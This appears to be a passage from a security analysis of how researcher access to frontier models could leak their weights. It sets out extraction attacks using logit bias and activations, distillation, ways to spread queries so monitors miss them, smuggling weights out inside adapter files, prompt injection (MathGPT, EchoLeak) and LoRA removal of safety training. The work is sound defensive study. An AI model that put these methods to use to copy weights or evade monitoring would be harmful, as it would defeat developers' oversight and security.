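y(i) = z(i) + B − c and y(R) = z(R) − c

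where c is a normalising term that is the same for both. Subtracting gives y(i) − y(R) − B = z(i) − z(R), the difference between the two original scores. One query reveals four such differences, and the attacker repeats it with other tokens until there are enough scores to run the attack.

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try this on five models that were available in January 2024. The table gives the costs they reported.

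| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers write at one point that they recovered the layer from all five models, but their results mark this step as not carried out on the last three, to protect the weights. The firm evidence that the layer can be recovered from a commercial model therefore comes from ada and babbage.

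The final layer of LLaMA 65B has about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4 percent of the model's 65 billion. For LLaMA 7B the share is about 1.9 percent, with both percentages calculated from the published sizes. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the final layer, because the rest of the model is not linear, and they saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer. Earlier attacks had recovered entire networks, but only small ones of a simple type.

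OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a provider could remove the bias option, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that use a bias and ask for log-probabilities at the same time. Refusing the combination makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it, because an attacker who can set a bias can still search for the value at which one token overtakes another.

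A research account that restores the bias option and the log-probabilities for an evaluator would reopen the attack that the developer closed to the public. If the account returns the full list of scores, the attack becomes far easier, because the attacker no longer has to reconstruct them. A little over 1,000 queries would then be enough for a model like ada, whereas the actual attack used up to 20 million. This comparison is an inference from the method. Hurel and colleagues include logits in their middle access level, while Charnock and colleagues reserve full logits for their deepest, so evaluators with the same nominal level of access could differ in whether they receive the full list of scores.

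Even so, the attacker gets only one layer. Extraction would become a way to steal the weights only if someone found a way to extract the remaining layers, or if part of a model proved useful to a thief by itself, which RAND considers an open question. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues still cited the work on ada and babbage as their example of stealing part of a commercial language model.

### Copying behaviour instead of weights

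Distillation avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't try to recover the weights. He collects many prompts and answers from the target model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. The student often has a different architecture, and its weights need not match the teacher's to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. If the student is smaller, its weights can't correspond one to one with the teacher's. *AI Insights*, a guide to distillation on the British government's website, compares a student of 8 billion parameters with a teacher of 70 billion.

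Distillation produces an imitation of the model, which may be enough for a thief. RAND counts it as an attack vector because it can give an attacker a functional equivalent of the model. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a stolen model that performs as well as the original in some area and one that gives the same answers to every input. Copying the weights achieves both, while distillation aims at the first, and only in the areas the attacker has asked about.

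A thief has a much better chance of imitating one of a model's skills than the whole model. According to *AI Insights*, a student typically reaches 80 to 95 percent of the teacher's quality on a narrow, well-defined task. It's likely to do poorly outside that task because its training data didn't include the relevant knowledge. Students trained on a broad mix of topics tend to sound plausible on all of them without being expert in any.

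Some extras in a research account make distillation more effective. Token probabilities show the student model how likely the teacher model was to produce other words, which a finished answer does not show. Training on the teacher's reasoning lets the student learn the steps that lead to an answer, and *AI Insights* recommends it for mathematics and other multi-step problems. The guide also advises teams to record every available signal from the teacher, including confidence scores. It is meant for legitimate projects, but a thief would presumably want the same data.

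Developers have reported large-scale distillation through ordinary accounts. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models through extensive automated querying. OpenAI alleged misuse of its API, not a break-in. About a year later, Anthropic reported that several labs had covertly copied its Claude model. *What Is Model Distillation?*, a guide by the software vendor Redwerk, cites Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the victim's own figures, reported second-hand, and they measure how much material the labs collected, not how well their models imitated Claude.

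The figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use. A researcher's account would have to allow far more exchanges to matter on this scale. If an evaluator could send 10,000 prompts a day (an invented figure) for 20 business days (the minimum period that Charnock and colleagues recommend), the total would be 200,000 prompts, or one-eightieth of the campaign against Claude. Someone planning a broad imitation of a model that is already public would gain little from stealing the evaluator's account, since fraudulent customer accounts can supply many more exchanges.

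Imitating a model in one narrow area takes far less data. *AI Insights* recommends starting with 2,000 to 5,000 good prompts in the chosen area, then adding examples over two or three rounds to correct the student model's weaknesses. The invented quota would cover the starting set in half a day. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities tend to focus on a few hazardous subjects, and they may use a version of the model that does not refuse. Their transcripts could therefore be close to ideal training data for the skill the developer most wants to contain. This is an inference, and none of these sources reports such a theft. If it is right, the evaluator's stored transcripts need protection as well as the account, because a thief who copies them doesn't need to send any queries.

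### How much could leave as text

A limit on output offers a different kind of protection, because it applies even if the defender has not foreseen the attack. Take an account that can receive 10 million tokens a day, and count each token as 4 bytes, which is generous for a vocabulary of 100,000. That is 40 megabytes a day. Weights of one terabyte would need

1,000,000 MB ÷ 40 MB per day = 25,000 days

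or about 68 years, even if every byte of output carried weight data. Ordinary answers carry nothing like that much, because the model is answering questions and not reading out its own parameters. The figure describes an intruder who has already got into the server and is using the text channel to smuggle the weights out.

A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight and that part of a model might be dangerous by itself. It advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. This shortens the 68 years to about seven, which is still too long to be useful to most thieves.

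RAND, however, estimates that exfiltrating all the weights at 100 tokens per second would probably take only months. That rate is 8.6 million tokens a day, slightly less than in the example above, so plain text at 4 bytes per token would take almost 80 years to carry a terabyte. Moving a terabyte in six months would require about 640 bytes per token. RAND does not explain its calculation, and the two estimates agree only if RAND assumed a smaller model or output that carries much more data per token than text.

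An API can also return a score for every possible token. With 100,000 possible tokens and 4 bytes per score, each token of output comes with 400 kilobytes of data. Ten million tokens a day would come with 4 terabytes, so an intruder who controlled the scores could move one terabyte in six hours. A developer who gives researchers full scores therefore has to limit bytes as well as tokens.

The number of accounts matters just as much. An attacker with the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported, each with the example's allowance, could divide the 25,000 days among them and finish in just over one day. This assumes the server lets all the accounts run at full rate, though a developer would probably notice them doing so. A limit on each account therefore protects the weights only if there is also a limit on the total across accounts.

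### RAND's protections against repeated querying

The security level benchmarks include several measures against an attacker who learns from a model's answers. RAND warns that AI-specific defences are new and that it considers them less reliable than most of its other measures. The last column of the table is an inference about how a special account for researchers could weaken each measure in the table.

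| Level | Measure | How a research account could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | The developer adds a secret text before each prompt, which reduces the user's control over the output | The evaluator may need to set or remove this text |
| SL3 | The developer limits the number of inferences per second for each set of credentials, across all simultaneous connections | Large evaluations need higher limits |
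| SL3 | People and software look for queries that resemble distillation or extraction, and block them | Systematic testing can look like distillation, so the developer may exempt it |
| SL4 | The system makes small random changes to outputs, for instance to the log-probabilities | Precise measurements need unaltered outputs |
| SL5 | Inference takes a constant time | An experimental server may not apply this |

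An attacker can get around a per-account limit by spreading queries over many fictitious customers, and the SL3 monitoring partly addresses this. RAND wants the developer to add up unusual behaviour across a user's sessions and across all users in the same period, so that it can spot such an attack. But Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often defeat systems that look for malicious patterns of queries.

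Another defense is to change outputs randomly, which RAND calls output reconstruction. According to Carlini and colleagues, enough noise in the scores would prevent the extraction of the final layer but could make the model less useful. If the system draws new noise for each request, an attacker can also reduce it by averaging. Repeating a query 100 times and taking the mean cuts the typical error to a tenth.

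Constant inference time is meant to hide what an attacker might learn from how quickly a model answers. Carlini and colleagues excluded timing from their attack by assuming that the API reveals only its output. They mention earlier work in which an attacker on the same server recovered the size of every hidden layer in a model. Measuring delays over the internet is harder, which may be why this protection first appears at the security level meant to defend against the most capable states.

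Another rule in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which may be the most important one for outside research, is that sufficiently capable models should have no separate API that bypasses the limits and monitoring. A special endpoint for evaluators could well be such an API. The measures it would bypass also include blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and questions about dangerous content, and evaluators have to send both for their work.

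A developer can deal with this by separating two kinds of control. Refusals and content filters prevent misuse, and an evaluator may have good reason to want them off. Query limits, logging and checks for distillation protect the weights, and they can stay on while the model answers questions it would normally refuse. Removing the monitoring would help a thief with every attack that takes many queries, while removing the filters does little to help copy the weights, apart from the narrow distillation described above.

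### Reaching the server through the model

The attacks described so far use the interface as its designers intended, but more often. An attacker may also try to write a prompt that leads a model that can run code to run harmful code on the server, which RAND calls prompt-triggered code execution. MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python programs, had this weakness. An attacker got GPT-3 to write a program that accessed the application's environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys.

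To get from there to the weights, the attacker has to run the harmful program on a machine that can reach them, or use it to find a key to such a machine. The program then needs permission to read the weights and a way to send them out. The MathGPT attack exposed secrets on the application's server, but the application only sent requests to GPT-3, so the model's weights were presumably stored elsewhere.

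This vector poses little risk when an account returns only text. Evaluators who test agents (models that act through tools) need more access. Hurel and colleagues list code execution, network access and authentication tokens as parts of the environment that an evaluator may use. The added risk to the weights depends on where the tools run. If they run on the evaluator's own machines, harmful code from the model may reach the evaluator's keys, but the weights are not stored there. If the developer hosts the tools, the code runs inside the developer's systems, and a weakness in the sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain the code) could be the first step towards reaching the weights.

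The attacker may not even need an account, because he can hide instructions in material that the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. Researchers at Aim Security found such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and named it EchoLeak. According to Hurel and colleagues, an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send private data to an outside server. The data at risk were internal files and messages, not model weights. But an evaluator's agent that reads web pages or email could pick up hidden instructions in the same way, so screening the evaluator would not prevent the attack.

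Query access also carries a risk from flaws in the serving software, which receives prompts, runs the model and returns answers. Such a flaw can let a user run code without the model's involvement. RAND thinks machine-learning software is less secure than what most engineers are used to, because it changes quickly and depends on a great deal of outside code. RAND's examples include ShellTorch, an exploit that let attackers run code on a widely used model server, and LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024. LeftoverLocals let one program read what another had left in a graphics processor's memory, which might include weights.

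If researchers query a public model through the same servers as customers, their accounts don't change this attack vector. But a separate service for an unreleased model may run newer code, including little-tested functions that return token probabilities or raw reasoning. It may also need another copy of the weights on another machine. That copy could be a bigger danger than anything a researcher does with the account, since RAND lists less secure copies as a separate attack vector. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, a developer keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that run nothing less secure, and minimizes outside code near them. A developer that serves evaluators from such a place avoids most of the added risk.

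### Stolen and forgotten accounts

Stealing an account is much easier than any of the technical attacks. According to RAND, even amateurs can automate social engineering on an enormous scale. Criminals can also get past ordinary two-step login by renting a phishing service for a reported $400 a month. The SL2 benchmark therefore requires hardware security keys for sensitive access, because a deceptive website can't easily defeat them.

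Programs that query a model usually identify themselves with an API key, a long password that they send automatically. Nobody is there to confirm each request by touching a hardware key, so anyone who copies the API key can use it until it expires. Programmers sometimes expose these keys by accident. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets, including API keys. Evaluators who publish their test code could make the same mistake.

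A thief who steals a researcher's account can do whatever the researcher could. With an ordinary query account, he still has to get from the model's answers to its weights by one of the routes above. An amateur may be able to steal the password, but the security level of the whole path depends on its hardest step. For stealing weights, then, the account gives him little beyond the queries it allows. Those queries can still help him a lot if the model is unreleased, because he has no other way to query it.

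The danger grows if the evaluator's login also works on the developer's other systems. In the breach of the American retailer Target, attackers first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network to reach more sensitive areas. Attackers could use an evaluator in the same way if the account for running queries also opened the developer's file storage, chat or internal network. For this reason, Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials as a risk that cuts across all the others. The developer can prevent the problem by giving the evaluator an account that can only query the model.

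An account can also stay open after its project ends, which Hurel and colleagues call access persistence. Their example is an Anthropic contractor that, according to Business Insider, left a folder of instructions for fine-tuning work open to anyone. The folder contained no weights, and there was no evidence that anyone misused it. A forgotten evaluator's account could be worse, because nobody would be comparing its use with the owner's normal pattern. At the invented quota of 10,000 prompts a day, an account left open for a year (260 business days) would allow 2.6 million exchanges, 13 times as many as the evaluation itself.

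RAND's SL3 benchmark requires people who do sensitive work with the weights to renew their access periodically. Applying the same rule to query accounts would inconvenience evaluators very little. It would also limit the damage from an unnoticed key theft, because the stolen copy would expire when the researcher's key did.

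## What fine-tuning access exposes

Fine-tuning access lets a researcher submit material for a training run that changes the model, whereas a query account only lets them use the model as it is. The training software has to read the weights, and how much this helps a thief depends mainly on what the researcher can send to that software.

Developers can offer fine-tuning in three ways. In a **data-only service**, the researcher uploads examples and the developer trains the model on them. In an **instruction service**, the researcher's program runs on the researcher's own computer and sends the developer commands from a fixed list. In a **code environment**, the researcher's program runs on the machines that hold the weights. This division is an inference from how existing services work. Charnock and colleagues instead divide fine-tuning by whether the researcher may also choose the loss function,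 which defines the goal of the training.

### Where outside material meets the weights

Training repeats a few steps. A program reads the examples and turns the text into tokens. The model processes a batch of them, and the loss function measures how far its predictions are from the desired ones. The program works backwards through the model to compute gradients and uses them to adjust the parameters. From time to time it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current parameters. The three arrangements differ in who controls each step and where it happens.

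| Step | Data-only service | Instruction service | Code environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file and making tokens | Developer's software on its servers | Researcher's computer | Researcher's code on the developer's servers |
| Deciding what to do next | Developer's software | Researcher's computer | Researcher's code on the developer's servers |
| Computing gradients and adjusting parameters | Developer's software | Developer's software, on command | Researcher's code, or software it calls |
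| Saving checkpoints | Developer's storage | Developer's storage, on command | Wherever the researcher's code may write |

As an example of fine-tuning through an API, Charnock and colleagues mention the data-only service that Microsoft's Azure cloud offered for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In such a service, the first of the developer's software to handle the researcher's file is a loading program. The developer can run this program on a separate machine that has no access to the weights and sends only token numbers to the training server. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the server can then reject anything except whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. Those numbers still affect what the model learns, but they can't make the server copy a file.

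Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, is a public example of an instruction service. InfoQ reported its release in *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). According to Thinking Machines, the user writes a Python script that runs on the user's own processor, while the company's servers do the heavy computation. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* contrasts this with services that just take a user's data and train on it. The main commands are `forward_backward`, which computes gradients, `optim_step`, which adjusts the parameters, `sample`, which generates text, and `save_state` and `load_state`, which save and restore a checkpoint.

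According to the documentation of retrain, a program that can train models through Tinker, the dataset and tokenizer load on the user's computer and the checkpoints stay on the server. Tinker therefore never has to open the researcher's dataset file, which makes it safer than a data-only service in this respect, but it offers more commands that an attacker can test for mistakes. For example, the `load_state` command would bring back the danger of opening outside files if it accepted a checkpoint made elsewhere. Tinker shows that researchers can work this way, but it provides no evidence about how well the interface resists theft, because the weights of the models it serves are already public.

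Custom loss functions test whether the list of commands is really fixed. If the researcher sends the function as a program and the server runs it, outside code has reached the weights. A developer can often avoid this by splitting the calculation. Suppose that the loss L depends only on the log-probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model gives to the tokens in the training text. The gradient for the trained parameters θ is then

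∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂pᵢ) · (∂pᵢ/∂θ)

The server sends the researcher one log-probability per token of training text. The researcher calculates the first factor in each product locally and sends back one number per token, and the server calculates the rest. Only numbers pass between them. The log-probabilities reveal far less than the full list of scores that makes it easy to extract a model's final layer. A loss that depends on the model's inner activations would require more than log-probabilities.

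In a code environment, the researcher's program has access to the weights at every step. An ordinary training program can save the weights with a single command, and a thief could use the same command to copy them. Only restrictions around the program can prevent this, such as limits on where it can write files and what data can leave the machine.

### Flaws in loading and training software

An attacker who controls a data-only account, or has tampered with an honest researcher's dataset, can try to exploit the program that loads the data. Some file formats used in machine learning can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. Other flaws occur when a program fails to check its input. A flaw of this kind became known in December 2023 in Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, and RAND reports that it let attackers run code remotely.

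Software that runs models can also let an intruder in after a model has loaded, as in ShellTorch, the attack on a model server described earlier. RAND also lists four critical vulnerabilities found in January 2024 in MLflow, a platform that teams use to track training runs and models. Several flaws in Ray, which spreads computing jobs across many machines, let attackers tamper with models, reach sensitive data and use victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. RAND notes that many leading AI companies used Ray. These cases date from 2024 or earlier, so they illustrate the kinds of flaws that occur but don't establish which products are unsafe now.

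These flaws exist whether or not a developer admits researchers, but an attacker needs a way to deliver the harmful input. If a model is unreleased and no customers can tune it, a fine-tuning service for researchers may give attackers their first way to do this. Their access to the weights then depends on which machine they take over. An intruder on a separate loading machine still has to break into the training server, while one already on the training server may be able to read the weights immediately.

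### Packages that arrive with the researcher

Machine-learning programs rely on packages that other people wrote, which in turn rely on other packages. An attacker can place harmful code in one of them and wait for a victim to install it. This happened to PyTorch-nightly, the prerelease version of PyTorch, which is one of the main tools for training models. Someone put a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, in place of a component called torchtriton. According to RAND, the package extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it.

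A data-only service doesn't change this vector, since the researcher doesn't choose any of the software and the developer faces the same danger when it trains models for itself. An instruction service doesn't change it either, as long as the researcher's packages stay on the researcher's computer. A malicious package there could steal the account's key, but the thief could use it only to run the listed commands.

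A code environment widens the attack vector because evaluators like to bring their own tools. Each tool may install packages that the developer has never checked and place them next to the weights. RAND cites a finding by the software company Synopsys that 48 percent of open-source codebases contained at least one known high-risk vulnerability. RAND also describes a case in which attackers hid harmful code in shared Google Colab notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code), and people who ran them could lose data from their Google Drive accounts. An honest evaluator who borrows a colleague's notebook could bring an attack into a developer's systems in the same way.

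### Jobs that share an accelerator

Training runs on expensive accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so operators prefer not to leave them idle. Moritz and Griggs (2025) point out that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, lets many users share the same GPUs efficiently. Sharing lowers the cost but puts different people's data on one machine.

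What can leak depends on whether the other users can run code. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that exposed data left in a GPU's memory, required a malicious process on the same system. A researcher in a code environment can start such a process, but users of a data-only or instruction service normally can't unless they have exploited another flaw. For example, if a developer lets an evaluator run code on a small, harmless model, and the scheduler assigns the job to a GPU that has just been running the company's flagship model, a flaw like LeftoverLocals might let the evaluator's code read fragments of the flagship model's weights. RAND also cites research showing that information can leak between components in systems with several GPUs or several applications.

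RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model, rather than fragments, through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. But a decryption key is much smaller and might be all a thief needs. The simplest protection is to run outside code on its own accelerators and erase their memory between jobs, though this gives up the savings from sharing hardware.

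Services that share a model between several people's add-ons must also keep those add-ons apart. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service that uses secure hardware to protect a single add-on, and leaves services with several owners to future work. It suggests alternating between different owners' add-ons and checking whether each request reaches the right one in memory. A failure could expose one researcher's work to another. It wouldn't expose the underlying model, unless the developer keeps valuable parts of its own product in add-ons.

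### What an adapter contains

The add-on that LoRA trains is called an adapter. *LoREnc* (2026) describes LoRA as a de facto standard for fine-tuning without retraining the whole model. The method leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. An input x then produces

W · x + B · (A · x)

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is a small number chosen in advance. The adapter for this matrix therefore has

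r × d_in + r × d_out = r(d_in + d_out)

parameters, compared with d_in × d_out in W. For a square matrix of width 16,384 and a rank of 16, this makes 16 × 32,768 = 524,288 parameters in the adapter, against 268,435,456 in the original. The adapter is exactly 512 times smaller, or about 0.2 percent of the size.

A researcher who downloads the adapter without the base weights can't run the tuned model, because the adapter only adjusts the output of those weights. The adapter becomes useful if the researcher can also query the base model through the developer's service, or if a thief obtains the base weights some other way.

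The file does reveal something about the model's design. The shapes of A and B show the width of each matrix, and the number of pairs can show how many layers the developer has tuned. Developers may regard such details as secret, as OpenAI did with the widths of two of its models. The adapter also contains faint traces of the base weights because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains, activations and gradients pass through the full model even when only the adapter changes. A researcher who could download a new adapter after every training step would therefore learn more than one who receives only the finished version, and would come close to having internals access.

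It would take at least 512 adapters of the size calculated above to hold as many numbers as the original matrix, even if every number revealed something new about the matrix. This lower bound comes only from counting, and none of these sources describes a way to reconstruct a model from its adapters.

Downloads are a greater concern if an intruder already controls the training server, because he could fill a file labelled as an adapter with pieces of the base weights. If we assume for simplicity that all the matrices in a one-terabyte model have the shape in the example, each adapter file would be about 2 gigabytes, and 512 of them would carry the whole model. At ten downloads a day, an invented figure, this would take 51 days, or about five if the useful part of the model is a tenth of the full size, as RAND advises developers to assume. Extracting the same model as text through the query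 account considered earlier would take decades. A limit on text output therefore protects very little if researchers may download adapters without a limit.

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping adapters on its servers and letting researchers use them there. *VeilTune* (2026) applies a stricter version of this idea to the reverse case, where the base model is public and the adapter is secret. During training, the data owner receives nothing that depends on the adapter, so there is nothing to query in an extraction attack. A closed-model developer could also return nothing during training, but an evaluator must eventually query the tuned model, and then the risks of query access apply.

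Adapters also leave a developer with fewer full copies of the model to guard. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so every finished project leaves another complete model in storage. A hundred projects on the one-terabyte model would leave 100 terabytes of extra copies, while a hundred adapters of the size above would take up only about 0.2 terabytes. RAND's catalogue lists less secure copies as an attack vector, and offering only adapters mostly avoids adding to this risk, as full fine-tuning does. This advantage disappears if the service merges each adapter into the base weights and saves the result.

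### Theft and tampering

Fine-tuning is seen as a security risk largely because it can change a model's behaviour. Hurel and colleagues rate write access HIGH for manipulating the model, bypassing its safeguards, weaponising it and retaining access after it should end. They cite work by Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) on using LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. Someone with fine-tuning access could use the same method to make a cautious model help with an attack, without having a copy of the model.

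The taskforce rates the risk of theft through write access only MED, and even this rating has little support. Its separate list of risks for each type of access mentions manipulation and safety bypass under write access, but not theft. For the copying of weights, its matrix cites an article by Unit 42, a security research group. The taskforce also uses this article to describe WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals used for phishing and malware. Its maker built WormGPT on GPT-J 6B, a model whose weights were already public, so the example illustrates what fine-tuning can do once someone has the weights, but not how it would help someone get them. The taskforce's experts may have had other reasons for the rating.

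RAND separates theft from tampering more sharply. It excludes tampering from its framework, and it also leaves training data poisoning out of its catalogue because poisoning is less likely to be part of a theft. It makes an exception for cases where a system's security depends on the model answering correctly. If a developer uses a model to detect malicious network traffic or prompt injection, an attacker who corrupts that model may be able to get past it and reach the weights.

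This could happen only if a researcher's fine-tuned model were used outside the experiment. As long as the model only answers the researcher's own questions, corrupting it does not weaken the developer's defences. It would become dangerous if staff later used it to filter traffic or gave it tools on internal systems, for instance to try out an improvement the researcher had found. Developers can prevent this by deleting outside adapters when a project ends and never loading them into internal tools. Both precautions are inferences from RAND's exception.

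On this evidence, data-only and instruction services put the weights at less risk than fine-tuning's reputation suggests. They let a researcher change the model, sometimes drastically, but doing so doesn't reveal the weights. A thief would also need a flaw in the service or a generous download allowance. A code environment is riskier, mainly because the researcher can run code beside the weights. A researcher who ran code there only to measure the model would have much the same opportunity to copy the weights as one who trained it.

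### RAND's rule on code that touches the weights

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, any code that accesses the weights should leave attackers few ways in, provide only simple forms of access, and contain as little outside code as possible, all of it well established and highly trusted. SL1 and SL2 have no such rule, so none of the three arrangements conflicts with it at those levels. How each arrangement fares at SL3 and above is an inference from the benchmarks.

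A data-only service can meet the rule at SL3 if a separate machine loads the data and a small, carefully reviewed program does the training. The developer's own software is a harder problem, because RAND considers platforms such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming GPUs) unlikely to be secure. A developer that trains with a standard installation has trouble meeting the rule even if it admits no researchers. At SL4, the developer has to rebuild the service, because RAND requires specialised hardware for every external interface. At SL5, weights outside production use have to stay on a completely isolated network, which would rule out remote fine-tuning of an unreleased model.

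An instruction service can also pass at SL3 if the list of commands is short and the researcher can send only numbers. Each added command gives an attacker more code to study. The service conflicts with the SL3 rule if it runs a loss function the researcher wrote or installs a package the researcher requested. Without such additions, it faces the same obstacles at SL4 and SL5 as a data-only service.

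A code environment in its usual form conflicts with the SL3 rule, because the researcher's program and all its packages access the weights directly. But RAND's SL3 limits also allow up to 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights if the system caps the output. Both provisions can be met if the researcher's program runs inside a sealed environment and the requirement to be minimal and trusted applies to the small program that controls what leaves it. Adapters, logs and error messages would then have to count toward the cap along with ordinary results.

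Even a sealed environment becomes hard to use at SL4, where RAND asks for strict lists of approved programs, especially in sandboxes. An evaluator who rewrites an experiment several times a day would need approval for each new version. At SL5, software may come only from the developer or an extremely reliable source, so the developer would have to review an outside researcher's code and take responsibility for it before it could run.

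## What access to model internals exposes

A developer can offer some forms of internals access through an API, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, while keeping the weights on its own servers. But a model computes its internal values by multiplying by its weights, so someone who sees enough of those values can work out the weights. The risk of theft depends on which values leave the server, how many, and who chooses them.

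### What researchers look for inside a model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Inside a layer, the main operation multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to produce a new list y:

y = W · x

The lists x and y are activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights in W stay the same for every text. A gradient measures how much a chosen result, such as the probability of a certain answer, would change if an activation or a weight changed slightly.

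Much safety research needs only activations. Tlaie and Farrell describe probes that estimate from activations how often a model makes things up, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are easier to interpret. Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Other methods change the activations. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations to push the model towards certain kinds of answers, such as more cautious ones.

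Gradients help researchers find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They also show which parts of an input most influenced a decision. Direct access to the weights helps researchers follow a computation from one matrix to the next, or edit the parameters to see what changes. It is less clear how often evaluators need direct access. Tlaie and Farrell place circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour to particular components, under grey-box access in their text but say in a caption that it needs white-box access.

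### Recovering weights from activations

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. A researcher sees that the input (1, 1) gives (5, 5) and the input (1, 2) gives (8, 9). The inputs differ only by 1 in the second number, so the difference between the outputs, (3, 4), is the second column of the weight matrix W. Subtracting it from (5, 5) leaves the first column, (2, 1), so the researcher has found all four weights from two input-output pairs.

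The same method works for a layer of any size. If the layer has d inputs, the researcher collects d independent input lists as the columns of a matrix X, and the corresponding outputs as the columns of Y. Then

Y = W · X, so W = Y · X⁻¹

For a square layer of width 16,384, the inputs X and outputs Y each contain 268 million numbers. At two bytes per number, X and Y together take up about 1.1 GB and the weight matrix W takes up 0.54 GB, so the researcher has to download twice as much data as the matrix contains. Producing that data requires very little text, because each token creates one input-output pair at every matrix it passes through. If a service returned the inputs and outputs of every matrix, about 16,400 tokens, or some 12,000 words, could in principle be enough to recover all the matrices with 16,384 inputs.

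Access to internals also removes the unknown matrix G that limited the attack by Carlini and colleagues on commercial models' final layers. A researcher who can read both the hidden state and the scores knows the final layer's input and output, and can solve for the layer itself.

A researcher who can change activations has an easier way. Setting the input to 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else makes the layer output the first column of W. Repeating this for each position reads out the whole matrix, and the researcher only needs to download the outputs, or 0.54 GB. Gradients allow much the same trick in reverse. The gradient at a layer's input depends on the gradient at its output:

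∂L/∂x = Wᵀ · ∂L/∂y

Here L is the result whose sensitivity the researcher is measuring, and Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. If the researcher can set the output gradient to 1 in the first position and 0 elsewhere, the server returns the first row of W.

These results follow from linear algebra, but no work discussed here reports using them to recover the inner matrices of a large model. They are another reason to rate reading internals HIGH for theft, as Hurel and colleagues do, because even if a developer blocks direct copying, weights could still leak through the activations it returns.

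### What makes recovery harder in practice

Rounding is one obstacle. Activations stored at two bytes per number have only two to four significant digits, and the calculation can magnify the rounding errors. In the small example, if the second input had been (1, 1.01) instead of (1, 2), its output would have been (5.03, 5.04). After rounding to two digits, both pairs would look the same, and the researcher could not work out the second column separately. The same problem can arise with real text, which often produces activations that vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. An attacker can average out some of the error by collecting more pairs than the minimum, and the directions that hardly vary probably matter less for ordinary use. Someone who can set activations directly largely avoids the problem.

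A bigger obstacle is that a service may not return both the input and the output of each matrix. It might return only one list of activations per layer. Several matrices, nonlinear functions, and attention, which mixes information from different tokens, lie between one list and the next, so the attacker can't find W by solving a single equation. He could still train a replacement for each layer on its recorded inputs and outputs, which amounts to distilling the model one layer at a time. This should be easier than imitating the whole model from its answers, because each layer is a much smaller target. That is an inference, and how much easier is an open question.

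Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. If a block handles one token in 16, an attacker needs about 16 times as much text to collect the same number of pairs from it. This slows the attacker down, but it only raises the total from 16,400 tokens to about 262,000.

The remaining obstacle is the amount of data. Stealing a full terabyte of weights by any method means moving at least about a terabyte out of the developer's systems, unless the weights can be compressed. Limiting output therefore helps here, as it does with text, but it helps less against distillation, because an imitation doesn't have to contain every weight of the original.

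### How much data activations carry

Take a model with 100 layers of width 16,000 that returns one activation list per layer at two bytes per number. Each token then produces

100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 MB

and the total reaches one terabyte after about 312,500 tokens. The text of a token takes up only about 4 bytes, so full activations carry 800,000 times as much data. An account with the 10 million tokens a day assumed earlier would need 68 years to move a terabyte as text, but only 45 minutes to move it as activations.

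Researchers rarely need all of this. The table shows how much less data the server returns if it does more of the analysis. The table uses the same invented model, and the figure of 50 features is also an example.

| What the server returns | Data per token | Tokens needed for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 3.2 MB | 312,500 |
| Activations from one layer | 32 KB | 31 million |
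| The 50 strongest features in one layer, at 6 bytes each | 300 bytes | 3.3 billion |
| Text | 4 bytes | 250 billion |
| One probe's score | 2 bytes | 500 billion |

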